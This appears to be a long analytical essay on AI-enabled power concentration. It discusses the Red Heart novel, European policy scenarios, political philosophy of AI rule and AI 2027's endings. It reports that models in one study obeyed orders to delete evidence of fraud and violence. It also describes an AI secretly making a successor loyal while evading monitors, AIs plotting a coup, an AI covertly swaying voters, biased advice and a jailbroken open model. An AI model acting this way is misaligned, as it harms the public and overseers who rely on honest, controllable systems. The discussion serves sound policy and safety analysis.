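Many models don't yet behave this way. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor messages at a fictional trading firm and told them to obey its chief executive and protect its profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud, confronts the chief executive and then sends a message saying he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the AI to delete the employee's messages. The models did so in 105 of 160 runs, and in 85 of those they had explicitly reasoned about the fraud or violence.

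Four models never obeyed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages all ten times, while its later GPT-5.2 refused all ten times and tried to get help for the employee. Developers can evidently train models to refuse such orders, but newer models don't always refuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro obeyed nine times. The experiment took place in January 2026, and some models may have realised it was a test.

Most steps towards power are less obviously criminal than covering up an attack. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take it from someone else. When a whole society would lose power to the user, they refused 41.3%. The requests didn't specify any method, so helping wasn't necessarily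 wrong.

Martorell and colleagues also varied how powerful the user already was. This made no detectable difference within any one type of request, and only a modest one when they combined the types. The models they tested were therefore not much more cautious with someone like Kastner's chief executive than with a newcomer, although he could do far more harm.

A law-following AI could block the company chief's plan in August 2027 if the plan was illegal and he had no other AI to use. In Kastner's scenario he has one that never refuses, so every capable model in the company would have to be trained to follow the law. The law would also have to forbid the right things. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are correct that a chief executive could legally order AIs to make their successors loyal to him, a law-abiding AI might help him do so. The committee in the slowdown ending has its own rule against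 this.

An AI that obeys the law could even protect a dictator who had already taken power. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Kastner's chief executive can get Congress to withdraw a law and could presumably get it to pass one. An AI that followed every new law would then enforce his wishes. To prevent this, its developers would have to teach it to tell a lawful government's laws from a usurper's decrees, and many people would object to a company making that judgement.

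### Can he trust his own AI?

The chief executive can't inspect Agent-5's goals any better than his rivals can. Kastner notes that if the AI were only using him and planned to turn on him later, it would look the same from outside. The executive would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, and Kastner hopes this will deter people from trying.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a human's coup attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. In Kastner's scenario, Agent-4 has to make its successor loyal to the chief executive without the company's monitors noticing. One reader argued that an AI able to do this could give its successor some other goal instead.

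This ought to frighten a careful plotter, but Kastner's chief executive might be less careful because he thinks the government is about to take his company. He might also tell himself that he isn't committed to anything, since he plans to decide later whether to use the loyal AIs, but by then he would be asking Agent-5 for advice on the decision.

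## Scenarios set in China and Europe

In Max Harms's novel *Red Heart* (November 2025), the Chinese state builds an AI that wants people to correct it. The state is trying to avoid the position of Kastner's chief executive, who can't be sure that his own AI isn't using him. Harms is an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that is very pessimistic about superintelligence. He first planned a story about an American project with a Chinese spy inside it. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he swapped the countries because the original idea was too much like his day job.

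### A secret project in Guizhou

The novel departs from real history in 2018, when the Chinese government decides that AGI is a military technology and starts investing enormous sums in it. By October 2023, when the story opens, China's secret project is ahead of the West. Harms defended this premise in *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, by arguing that China is much better than the West at concentrating state resources on one aim.

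The CIA sends Chen Bai, who left China years earlier, to infiltrate the project's laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou. He poses as an alignment expert and gets a job there. According to the blurb in Corrections Bookstore's *Red Heart* listing, he expects a terrible weapon but finds Yunna, the world's first AGI, who seems to promise a harmonious future.

The novel is weak evidence about how the Communist Party would treat such an AI. Harms isn't Chinese, and he researched the country largely by reading. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, he says he likes writing characters he disagrees with, including several kinds of Chinese communist. In the comments on the LessWrong review *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, one reader objected that the book depicts China inaccurately. Harms answered that several Chinese people had read it before publication and found it broadly authentic, and he asked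 what those readers had missed. A commenter replied that it was "actually insane" for a character to talk sincerely about moral philosophy with his Party boss.

### An AI that wants correction

A corrigible AI accepts correction from those it serves. Harms considers an AI that is becoming more powerful than its principal, his word for the person or group it works for. If the AI is corrigible, the principal still knows what is happening and can step in to fix its mistakes or shut it down. The enchanted brooms in Disney's *Fantasia* aren't corrigible, because they keep fetching water after Mickey Mouse tells them to stop.

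Corrigibility involves more than obedience. In one of Harms's examples, the principal orders a shutdown without knowing that a spy in the server room is waiting to tamper with the machine. A corrigible AI warns the principal about the spy before shutting down, while a merely obedient one shuts down without mentioning the spy.

In its early research, MIRI tried to combine corrigibility with some other goal, such as making the world better. An AI with that second goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't improve anything once it is off. Yunna's builders follow Harms's own proposal, Corrigibility as a Singular Target, and try to make corrigibility her only goal. She would still do useful work, because carrying out a request is a way of accepting correction. If her principal asks for lunch, he has told her how he wants her to behave, so she orders it.

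Harms doesn't promise that this would work. He says nobody knows whether an AI that was 99% corrigible and 1% devoted to making paperclips would help its builders remove the flaw or escape and make paperclips. He used to compare repairing a nearly corrigible AI to a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Jeremy Gillen, his opponent in the debate, convinced him that this comparison was too reassuring, because a little more training can change an AI's behaviour a lot.

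Gillen also objects that an idea that seems simple to people may not be simple for the training process, which might produce a different goal that fits the same examples. Harms answers that corrigibility is at least much simpler than a full account of morality. He would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence yet, and recommends corrigibility only to those who build one anyway.

### Who gets to correct it

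Yunna's principal is one man. According to the LessWrong review, the main character says something embarrassing to her and asks her not to tell her principal. She replies that she will, and that she will also report his attempt to keep it secret.

In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the members of the Oversight Committee can all read one another's conversations with the AIs. Yunna is that open only with her principal. This would greatly help a dictator, since officials tend to hide bad news from someone who can ruin them. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Beating China to ASI* (2025) blames the Party's worst disaster on yes-men who convinced Mao that China had achieved agricultural miracles. A ruler with an AI like Yunna would learn about a failed harvest, and also which of his ministers was complaining about him.

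Harms told 80,000 Hours that any plan for a corrigible AI must specify who the AI's principal is. He allows that it could be one person, a committee, a process or even all of humanity. "The Chinese state" is too vague an answer, because it could mean the head of the project, the ministry that pays for it, the Politburo or the general secretary, and their aims may differ.

A corrigible AI that serves the head of the project would presumably warn him if the Party decided to dismiss him, just as it would warn him about a spy. The Party could instead have the AI serve whoever holds a certain office. Somebody would then have to tell the AI who holds it, and a plotter who could send that message could take power without military force.

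A committee may not be safer, because its members' preferences may not combine into a single preference. For example, three members might have to choose between building more data centres, pausing, and sharing the AI with other countries.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | Build | Pause | Share |
| Li | Pause | Share | Build |
| Wang | Share | Build | Pause |

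Two of the three prefer building to pausing, two prefer pausing to sharing, and two prefer sharing to building. Whichever of these the AI chooses, a majority would prefer one of the others. Its makers would have to give it a voting rule, and whoever set the order of the votes could often decide the result.

Bayesian Investor's mostly favourable review, *Red Heart* (2025), calls the novel's treatment of this problem "frustratingly brief". The blogger complains that Harms implies, without much justification, that humanity may have to give up on letting large numbers of people influence the leading AI.

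A purely corrigible AI also has no reason to refuse an order on moral grounds. Harms accepts that it would leave moral judgement to its principal and would help bad people do bad things. Aschenbrenner wanted superintelligence to follow the law, but a ruling party that worries about its generals might much prefer Harms's design. In *AI 2027*, the Communist Party falls to a coup planned by AIs, and a truly corrigible AI would have warned the Party.

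The next paragraph touches on how the novel ends.

Harms avoids describing the ending in either interview. One reader in the LessWrong discussion finds it realistic that by the end Yunna's makers would believe they had probably succeeded, and guesses they are about 80% confident. If they are right, power lies with whoever can correct her, which in Bayesian Investor's reading may have to be a small group. By the same guess, there is a one-in-five chance that she isn't corrigible and nobody really commands her. Bayesian Investor thinks Harms wants to stress how much luck a good ending would take.

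### A Chinese or an American principal

The blogger Bayesian Investor has only a minor preference for an American superintelligence over a Chinese one, assuming that either would be aligned with at least one person, though many Americans would consider the Communist Party the worst possible principal. The blogger argues that someone who gained control of the world through such an AI would have little reason to fear dissent and little to gain by hurting people, so even slight altruism might be enough for a good outcome. The main danger would be a psychopath, and the blogger argues that possible leaders within each country differ far more in this respect than the two countries do.

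This argument is stronger for the ruler's first year than for his thirtieth. A kind ruler might become cruel or senile, or leave his position to a cruel son, and an AI that had removed every threat to him would also have removed every way to replace him. Institutions also affect who is in a position to control the AI. Still, the argument weakens the case for racing China, because winning would preserve American democracy only if American institutions survived the victory.

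### Ten endings for European officials

If the leading projects are American and Chinese, no European government controls either. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the Centre for Future Generations study that used nine yes-or-no conditions, presents five scenarios, each with two endings, to help policymakers prepare.

The think tank had started with 25 possible drivers of AI's future and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another. It then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that didn't fit together. For example, it ruled out an arms race in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, because governments would have less reason to race. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 2⁷ = 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter of them, so a few judgements could rule out most of the combinations.

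The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it didn't consider such futures unlikely. A European government that wanted to avoid depending on American companies would probably hope for such a future.

The think tank arranged the scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In Plateau, progress stalls and many groups have good AI. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. In Diplomacy, an alarming incident leads governments to cooperate. The other two scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff.

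### The threat to leave

The AIs in Big AI are far from superintelligent. They can carry out long projects but still make serious errors, so people have to supervise them. By mid-2027, three American companies have about 85% of the world market for advanced AI.

In the ending called Silicon Blackmail, the European Union tries to limit how companies use data to train AI. The three companies jointly warn that they might have to offer Europeans a worse service or leave. European firms that depend on them predict millions of job losses. After months of talks, the EU weakens its rules in return for small concessions and calls the result a victory. The companies then make similar threats against American states that want to test hiring and lending systems for bias.

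By 2029, politicians write regulations to avoid provoking the companies. Elections still take place, and people keep most of their civil liberties. This resembles deference, since officials keep the right to decide but rarely use it against the companies' wishes. However, they give way because they can't do without the service, whereas the officials in *AI 2027* follow an AI because they trust its advice.

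In the Centre for Future Generations' web edition, by contrast, the European Commission refuses to give in, and a senior official declares that Europe "will not be blackmailed". Within weeks, American companies begin to pause their operations across the EU, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running. Refusing is more painful at first, but it gives Europe a strong reason to build its own systems, whereas giving in teaches the companies that threats work.

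In the web edition's other ending for Big AI, The Agent Economy, Europe resists American lobbying with much less pain. A fictional European company, NimbusAI, has trained a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. One American company carries out its threat to leave, but the other four stay. A few governments then try out AI agents in education, healthcare and legal aid. The European and community-built alternatives are slightly worse than the American systems, but good enough that dissatisfied users can often switch.

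The threat in Silicon Blackmail also depends on the companies acting together. If three companies each had a third of the European market and two of them left, the third could triple its sales by staying. Özcan and colleagues assume the companies coordinate, and the web edition mentions rumours of an informal agreement to divide the world market. Competition authorities might therefore do more for European independence than data-protection authorities, if they acted before the companies became indispensable.

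European governments could also run downloadable models on their own computers. In Plateau they do this to add AI to public services without sending sensitive data elsewhere. But in one of its endings, Decentralised Mayhem, a research group breaks the safeguards on a powerful downloadable model, and uncensored copies spread online. Hackers use them against shops, delivery networks and local governments. Smaller businesses then pay the big AI companies for protection, so they still depend on those companies.

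### Principals and users

Harms distinguishes an AI's principal from its users. A company can tell its AI to help the public, and the AI will do so until a request conflicts with what the company wants. In Silicon Blackmail, European ministries are only users. Their AI may work very well, but its principal is an American company that can withdraw it at any time. Corrigibility would make withdrawal easier, because a corrigible AI wouldn't resist the order to stop serving Europe.

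The principal could also influence the advice its users get. In Diplomacy, an audit during trials for the American government finds that an AI for military logistics and targeting keeps recommending strategies that favour the company behind it, even when they go against the national interest. A European ministry with less access to the system might never discover such a bias.

Under Yunna's principal, Chinese citizens would have a government that commands its AI, but they couldn't vote that government out. Europeans in Silicon Blackmail can vote their government out, but the next one will depend on the same companies. Neither group has any say in what the AI's principal wants, and whether they are entitled to a say is a question about the right to rule.

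In Licensed Utopia, an ending of Diplomacy, European governments have some control. Researchers learn to detect deception in AI and find a reliable way to align it. In 2031 the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that requires companies to get a licence to build advanced AI. The companies accept inspections and pay a 25% tax, which the countries share according to population and need. Each year the countries can vote by supermajority to allow more capable models.

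Only a few companies get licences, and they become very powerful. After a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model, the EU proposes keeping the most advanced models in secure public facilities, where companies could use them but not hold copies. Public bodies would then control the off switch instead of the companies. The companies object that innovation would stall without direct access to the models, and this time other governments take their side.

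## Do the scenarios give anyone a right to rule?

In Licensed Utopia, governments vote on how capable AI may become. In most of the other scenarios, nobody asks the people who will live under the AI whether they accept it, although many of them end up richer and healthier than any earlier generation. Philosophers have long debated whether a ruler can earn the right to rule by governing well, and their arguments apply to a superintelligence with little change.

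### The case for accepting AI rule

The best argument for AI rule begins with people whom present governments fail. Imagine a farmer whose local hospital has no medicine because an official sold it. She can vote, but every candidate comes from the same few families. An aligned AI in charge of the health ministry would take no bribes, notice the theft within a day and answer her in her own language. Put generally:

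1. Political decisions can be better or worse, and bad ones ruin or end lives.
2. A capable, aligned AI would decide much better than present governments do.
3. Whoever would decide best should rule.
4. So the AI should rule.

Critics of expert rule often attack the second premise. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that good enough expertise is often unavailable on complex political issues. Landemore, a theorist whose work is discussed in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), holds that diverse people who deliberate together outperform individual experts, however capable. These objections work fairly well against a panel of economists but are weaker against a superintelligence, which might have the missing expertise and could run a million copies of itself to argue with one another. However, copies of one model would probably share many blind spots.

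People also need to know which expert to trust. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens in a divided society normally have either no reason to obey experts or reason to obey different ones. In *AI 2027*, citizens can't tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one by its record in office, so they would need inspectors they could trust before they had good reason to obey it.

If she had them, the argument would depend on its third premise. The philosopher David Estlund rejects that premise, but he once wrote that if some people know what society ought to do, there is a strong but not conclusive reason to give them power. The economist Bryan Caplan went further in a debate with Estlund, writing in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seemed to him a much better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us".

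### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the step from knowing best to ruling the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor knows more about surgery than her patient does, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Someone who claims to know best about politics may be right, Estlund writes, "but what makes you boss?" His own argument is roughly this:

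1. A ruler may force people to obey only if every reasonable point of view could accept the justification for that ruler's power.
2. Some reasonable people would doubt that the AI knows best, even if it does.
3. So knowing best doesn't by itself give the AI a right to rule.

Estlund doesn't count every point of view as reasonable. He excludes people who think their race should rule others, for example, but includes many people who are mistaken. If one religion were true, its leaders would know something important that atheists don't, but they would still have no right to impose their doctrine on atheists.

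Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too, and without knowing better. If economists stopped voters from imposing a tariff, he argued, they would be protecting consumers from the voters. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate but need a better justification than expertise. A vote doesn't require anyone to accept that their neighbours are wiser. But a coin toss is fair too, so Estlund also requires democracy to do better than chance. He compares it to a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because a trial is a decent way of finding out who is guilty.

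Caplan thought this came close to a circular defence of democracy, and much does depend on who counts as reasonable. If a superintelligence had a long and well-inspected record, reasonable people might have few doubts about its medical advice or its bridge designs. But politics also involves questions such as how much risk of disaster to accept for faster growth, or whether digital minds should have rights. A reasonable person could trust the AI's engineering and still doubt its answers to these questions. Estlund's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that sets a country's aims than against one that works out how to achieve them.

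### A kind master

Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if nobody doubted the AI's wisdom. In his account, people are free only if no one else has uncontrolled power over their choices. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) uses the ancient Roman example of a slave who can do as he likes only because his kindly master lets him. Pettit also imagines a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them.

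1. A person is free in a choice only if nobody else can interfere with it at will.
2. A ruler whom the people can't control can interfere at will, however kind that ruler is.
3. So people under such a ruler are not free.

A state can't avoid having power over its citizens, so Pettit wants them to share control of that power equally. Laws and entrenched rights should limit what officials can do. Courts and a free press should let people challenge officials, and elections should let people replace them. Someone who loses a political argument should then be able to put it down to bad luck, without suspecting that the system was rigged. Pettit calls this the tough-luck test.

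If people can retrain an aligned AI, they have the power to make it cruel. This is true even if, as a defender of AI rule might reply, the AI has no whims and could not turn cruel by itself. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that whoever effectively controls a system holds the power, and the system is only a tool.

Pettit's argument also counts against the farmer's present government. He wants the state to guarantee people the basics, because those who lack them depend on someone else's goodwill, as the farmer depends on the official who sold the medicine. She would gain a lot from an AI that ran the hospital's supplies, but to satisfy Pettit, she and her fellow citizens would also need some way to correct or dismiss whoever gave the AI its orders.

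Lazar accepts that the good an AI does might sometimes outweigh such objections. But he thinks those who hold power need more than a good purpose. They must also use it in the right way, which includes explaining decisions and letting people contest them, and they must be the right people to hold it. He doubts that an AI could ever meet all three standards, and compares handing power to one with inviting in a "benevolent but capricious human dictator". An AI that researchers had learned to align and understand may not be capricious. His point about self-government would still apply, since a people that had handed its decisions to a reliable AI would no longer be making them.

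### An adviser, a committee and a treaty

The President who signs whatever her AI drafts can answer Estlund's objection, because her election gives her authority and the adviser claims none. Pettit would ask whether anyone can manipulate her through the adviser, since he counts misleading people about their options as interfering with their choices. She need not be dominated by anyone if the adviser is honest and she can get a second opinion. But a developer that can secretly slant the advice dominates her, even if it never uses that power.

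The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has a weaker claim to rule. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President describes experts who understand Safer-4 and know how to use it, which is the expert/boss fallacy almost word for word. Pettit thinks independent, unelected officials should set interest rates and run statistics offices, because elections would tempt them to please their supporters. But he wants such bodies to have a narrow task, work in the open and answer for what they do. The committee commands a superintelligence that can work on almost anything, and it keeps its records from the public.

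A treaty-bound AI such as Consensus-1 raises a different problem, because its makers design it to resist later orders. Pettit thinks some rules should be hard to change, such as those protecting free speech or the vote, but he would let the people amend most of the others, perhaps by a referendum that needs a large majority. Nobody can amend the 2028 treaty. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) begins with Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. A ban on surprise attack might still deserve permanent protection from amendment, but such protection is harder to defend for a secret division of space.

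Consensus-1 also leaves people without an alternative. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar observes that companies often align a model with human values by removing options from its users. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether experts wrong an AI's users by choosing its values. They think the more promising complaint is that the experts coerce users, but it works only if an AI's alignment can coerce someone. A chatbot that refuses a request hardly coerces a user who can switch to another. The complaint is much stronger against Consensus-1, which controls what AIs may run at all.

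### Judging the 2028 election

The presidential election in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending is a good test of these arguments because it falls between a sham and a normal election. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "mostly fair".

**Fair procedure.** Both parties get the same help from the AI, whereas many real campaigns have unequal funding. But the public's version of Safer-4 has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. These probably help the Vice President, because his opponent's best issue is that the wrong people control the AIs, and voters who feel comfortable with AI will worry less about that.

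Lazar points out that in an evenly divided electorate, someone who can influence every voter by a fraction of a percent may have a great deal of power over the result. The Vice President has a five-point lead in September, and the instructions would account for all of it if they had moved just one voter in 40 from his opponent to him. The peace treaty is a more obvious explanation, but nobody could easily find out how much each contributed, and most people don't know there is anything to look for.

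**Results.** Americans get peace and an end to poverty within about a year. Someone who judged governments only by results might call this election the best in history.

Estlund's comparison with a jury suggests why good results aren't enough to give anyone a right to rule. A vigilante who happens to hang a guilty man has still done wrong, because he had no right to decide. The results also look worse from China, where the government has accepted a treaty that secretly allows America to overthrow it.

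The election fails the publicity test most clearly. Voters don't know the committee's members, their AI's instructions or the treaty's real terms. Some secrecy about weapons is reasonable in an arms race, but an enemy would gain little from learning the members' names and the committee's voting rules. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the philosopher Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. The committee may have treated both parties equally, but voters can't check whether it did.

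Voters could have chosen the opponent, who wanted Congress to control the AIs. But by the time he took office in January 2029, more than half the chips might already have been under the treaty's control and no one else's, and the executives would still have been on the committee. Voters therefore had a real choice of president, but may no longer have been able to reverse the most important thing the previous president had done.

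Winning the election gives the Vice President a decent claim to govern as earlier presidents did. Estlund thinks laws from an imperfect democracy can still bind people, and a tax that Congress passed in 2029 would probably bind Americans. But the election gives the committee no right to command a superintelligence, because nobody asked voters whether it should.

Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest a similar standard in a note to their Appendix V. They would count it as subverting democracy if the committee hid the extent of its power by permanently denying people honest superintelligent AI. The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* fails their test if the committee's power is one of the topics on which people's AI advisers aren't honest in 2029, and the restriction is permanent.

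### Agreeing with something that can persuade anyone

A government could ask people whether they want AI rule. Suppose it does so in 2030, and 95% say yes after talking to the AI for a month.

1. Consent gives a ruler authority only if it depends on the judgement of the person who consents.
2. If an AI can get almost any answer from almost anyone, the answer depends on what the AI is trying to get.
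3. So a yes obtained by such an AI gives it no authority.

The second premise needs some care. A good mathematics teacher persuades nearly all her pupils that a proof is valid, and they aren't wrong to believe her. They can check the steps, so she would find it much harder to persuade them of a false theorem. Likewise, the 95% would mean something if the AI could have won that support only for a good arrangement, but not if it could have won it for any arrangement it liked. A perfectly honest AI might refuse to use that ability, but voters would have to know it was honest, and they couldn't learn this from the AI itself.

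Estlund adds two older limits on consent. Agreeing under threat doesn't count as consent, and people can't consent to something without realising it. He therefore rejects John Locke's view that people consent to a state by enjoying its benefits. By the same reasoning, Americans who accept a basic income in 2029 haven't consented to the committee's rule.

Need can also force agreement, much as a threat can. Carvalho retells an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the American government a plan to clear the national debt. The government doesn't follow the plan exactly, and the economy collapses. The yogurt, which had expected this failure, offers a rescue in return for supreme executive power. By then the government has no good alternative, and it agrees. Carvalho reads the yogurt as the elite that will control AI, and thinks people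 should ask "who controls those who control the AI".

Defenders of AI rule might argue that it doesn't need actual consent. Estlund himself thinks people can be under an authority they never accepted if it would have been wrong to refuse it, and it might be wrong to refuse a ruler who would save millions of lives. But he uses this idea to defend democracy partly because he thinks no other system acceptable from every reasonable point of view would serve justice better. To pass the same test, an AI ruler would have to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view and serve justice at least as well as any other acceptable system.

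A government that wanted a meaningful answer could ask the public about AI rule before the AI became so persuasive, or forbid the AI to discuss the question. It could also let people consult AIs from other developers. Consent that expired after a few years would be even safer, provided people could really take back control if they voted no. In the British persuasion experiments, most of the effect had faded a month later, so a second vote would help most if the AI didn't discuss the question between votes.

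### Were outsiders owed a say?

The committee in *AI 2027* puts off deciding whether the Spec should serve foreigners too, but the AIs divide up space within months anyway. Under one compromise the committee considers, each member's view would get equal weight, so 10 to 20 people would decide how much everyone else counts.

The argument for including foreigners has two premises: people are owed some control over a power that rules them, and whoever commands a superintelligence will rule people abroad. If both are true, foreigners are owed some control over that power.

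The second premise isn't true of everything a powerful country does. American interest rates affect farmers in Brazil, but hardly anyone thinks Brazilians should therefore vote in American elections. Planning another country's revolution and setting up a world government are much closer to ruling. So is deciding who will own the resources of space, because people who get no share can't find another. Silicon Blackmail falls somewhere in between, because the American companies don't make Europe's laws but can force Europe to change them.

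People in other countries could have a say without voting for president. Americans are only about 4% of humanity, so everyone else would easily outvote them in a worldwide election, and they would be unlikely to agree to one. Pettit argues that an international order should protect peoples from domination by one another and by multinational bodies. In practice, that might mean letting other countries see a treaty's full terms, refuse terms that bind them and inspect the AI that enforces it. Licensed Utopia comes closest to this, since dozens of countries vote on the limits and share the tax.

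China is a harder case because nobody elected its government. The Communist Party's signature is weak evidence of what Chinese people want, and some might welcome the Party's fall. But this doesn't give an American committee the right to choose their future, and deceiving the Party didn't give the Chinese public any more of a say.

### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

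- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail may not be achievable yet. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

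Even if people could meet Burnham's principle, several of the scenarios would satisfy it only in form. In L Rudolf L's 2040, presidents and company owners still make the final decisions, but they no longer understand what they are approving. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe collective self-determination as a society's capacity to form shared judgements and act on them through accountable institutions. People in 2040 still have the institutions but have lost most of their capacity to form those judgements. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, Agent-5 asks permission for important decisions, and officials who believe they are in control nearly always grant it.

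In other scenarios humans do control the AI, but only a very small number of people hold that control. Kastner's company chief commands his AI completely. Yunna in *Red Heart* would pass almost any test of human control because she wants to be corrected, though only by one man. The Oversight Committee also passes until the new chips are in place. After that, Consensus-1 fails even a formal test, because no human can overrule it.

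Under Burnham's other guardrails, independent experts might find the company chief's secret loyalty if they could examine the training data, and a duty of openness might expose Safer-4's instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. But none of his four guardrails specifies who may give a powerful AI its orders. Burnham came closer when he said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This would rule out the company chief and, on a strict reading, the committee. It would also be very hard to get the G20 to agree to this, because China is a member.

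## Would those in control give it up, and could control be spread from the start?

Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI, but whoever already commands it would have to let them. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee commands a superintelligence in 2028 and still allows a fairly normal election. In Appendix V, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this arrangement can't last. Cheap AI would help people find out how much power the committee has, and they would demand that it hand that power to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to either do so or use the AIs to subvert democracy, in which case it could probably stay in power indefinitely.

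### Surrender or seizure

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee that controls the AIs could plausibly either keep control or give it up. In the second case, a few members who would rather see power widely shared learn that others are plotting against democracy, and they tell the press or Congress. Congress then demands control of the AIs. It could do little if every AI in the army, industry and government opposed it. But if the committee is split, the AIs won't work for only one side, and some wavering members may not want to defend the less democratic side in public. Control then passes to Congress, which is larger and so more likely to include people who care about outsiders. From there it might return to the public.

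A split would be much less help to Congress if a bare majority of the committee could still command all the AIs.

Ambitious members with no scruples begin the seizure. They could purge their colleagues, overrule them or win them over with concessions. Other members may have broken the law on the way up, and fear that a superintelligence working for the public would find out. The AI could also give members the most convenient route to power in history, with little risk of failure and no violence. They might even keep elections, if the AI could manage public opinion well enough that voters always agreed with them.

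Safer-4 can foresee all this in 2028, and a member who expects a struggle later has a reason to start it early. So Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members would most likely have fought it out in 2028. By 2030 they probably all know whether their hold on power is secure, even if nobody outside the group can tell, so a public campaign that began then might be two years too late.

### When rulers have given up power

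The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century mainly because they feared revolution. Elites could break a promise of poor relief once the threat of revolution had passed, but they couldn't easily take back the vote.

In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800. He found that a deliberate choice by rulers could explain at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers blundered while trying to prevent democracy. They called elections and lost them, started wars they couldn't win, or chose a successor who turned out to be a democrat.

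An obedient superintelligence would remove most of these causes.

| What made rulers give way | Example | With an obedient superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers wouldn't fight for them | Philippines, 1986: troops refused to attack the crowds protecting army rebels | Drones and robots follow orders |
| Workers went on strike | Poland, 1988: strikes pushed the Communists into talks with the Solidarity union | AIs do the work |
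| People withheld their money | Britain, 1832: reformers urged savers to withdraw gold from the Bank of England | Revenue comes from AI companies |
| Rulers misjudged their own strength | Chile, 1988: Augusto Pinochet held a plebiscite on his rule and lost | The AI warns them |
| Enough of them accepted change | Spain, 1976: the parliament Franco left behind voted 425 to 59 for the reform that ended it | Still possible |

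The fourth row may matter most, given Treisman's finding. Dictators have often had advisers who were afraid to tell them they were unpopular, but fear wouldn't stop Safer-4 from telling them.

The surrender in Appendix V relies almost entirely on the last row. Chile gives some reason to think this can be enough. On the night of the plebiscite, Pinochet wanted emergency powers, and the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, later said he had refused to sign the order. The junta had long made its laws by unanimous vote, so its members were used to having a veto. Pinochet also had some protection after he left the presidency, since he kept command of the army until 1998 and an amnesty covered many of the regime's crimes. Congress could offer the committee something similar, which might win over members who fear exposure, though not the ambitious ones.

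But each Chilean commander had his own troops, while the committee's members share one set of AIs, so a veto would protect them only if the AIs respected it. In early 2028 most soldiers and workers are still human, so the older causes still have some effect, but by 2030 they have very little.

### Concentration without a coup

Power can also collect in a few hands without anyone deciding to seize it. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues this in her 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. In her account, AI displaces workers, who lose political influence along with their economic power. The few people in charge of the leading AI systems gain that power and influence, and the public finds it harder to understand what is happening or to organise against it. A coup could speed up this process.

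Kokotajlo describes a similar danger in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). One to three companies could take over nearly all work while choosing their AIs' values in secret, and a slight bias in their chatbots could swing elections undetected. As in Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, the government would also have less reason to care about people it no longer needs.

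Appendix V's whistleblower would have trouble here, because there may be no plot to reveal and each step may be legal. There may also be no moment when anyone has to choose between giving up control and seizing it. It would be safer if control never became concentrated.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is an attempt to prevent it. Kokotajlo wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation and its consequences as a prediction. The American government makes wise choices because the story requires them, but China behaves as the team expects, which includes trying to cheat.

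The main steps are these:

1. In 2029 America and China agree not to race. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.
2. Both countries declare their computing hardware, and the world stops training new models for a time. Inspectors trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and governments move them to data centres that the other side can audit.
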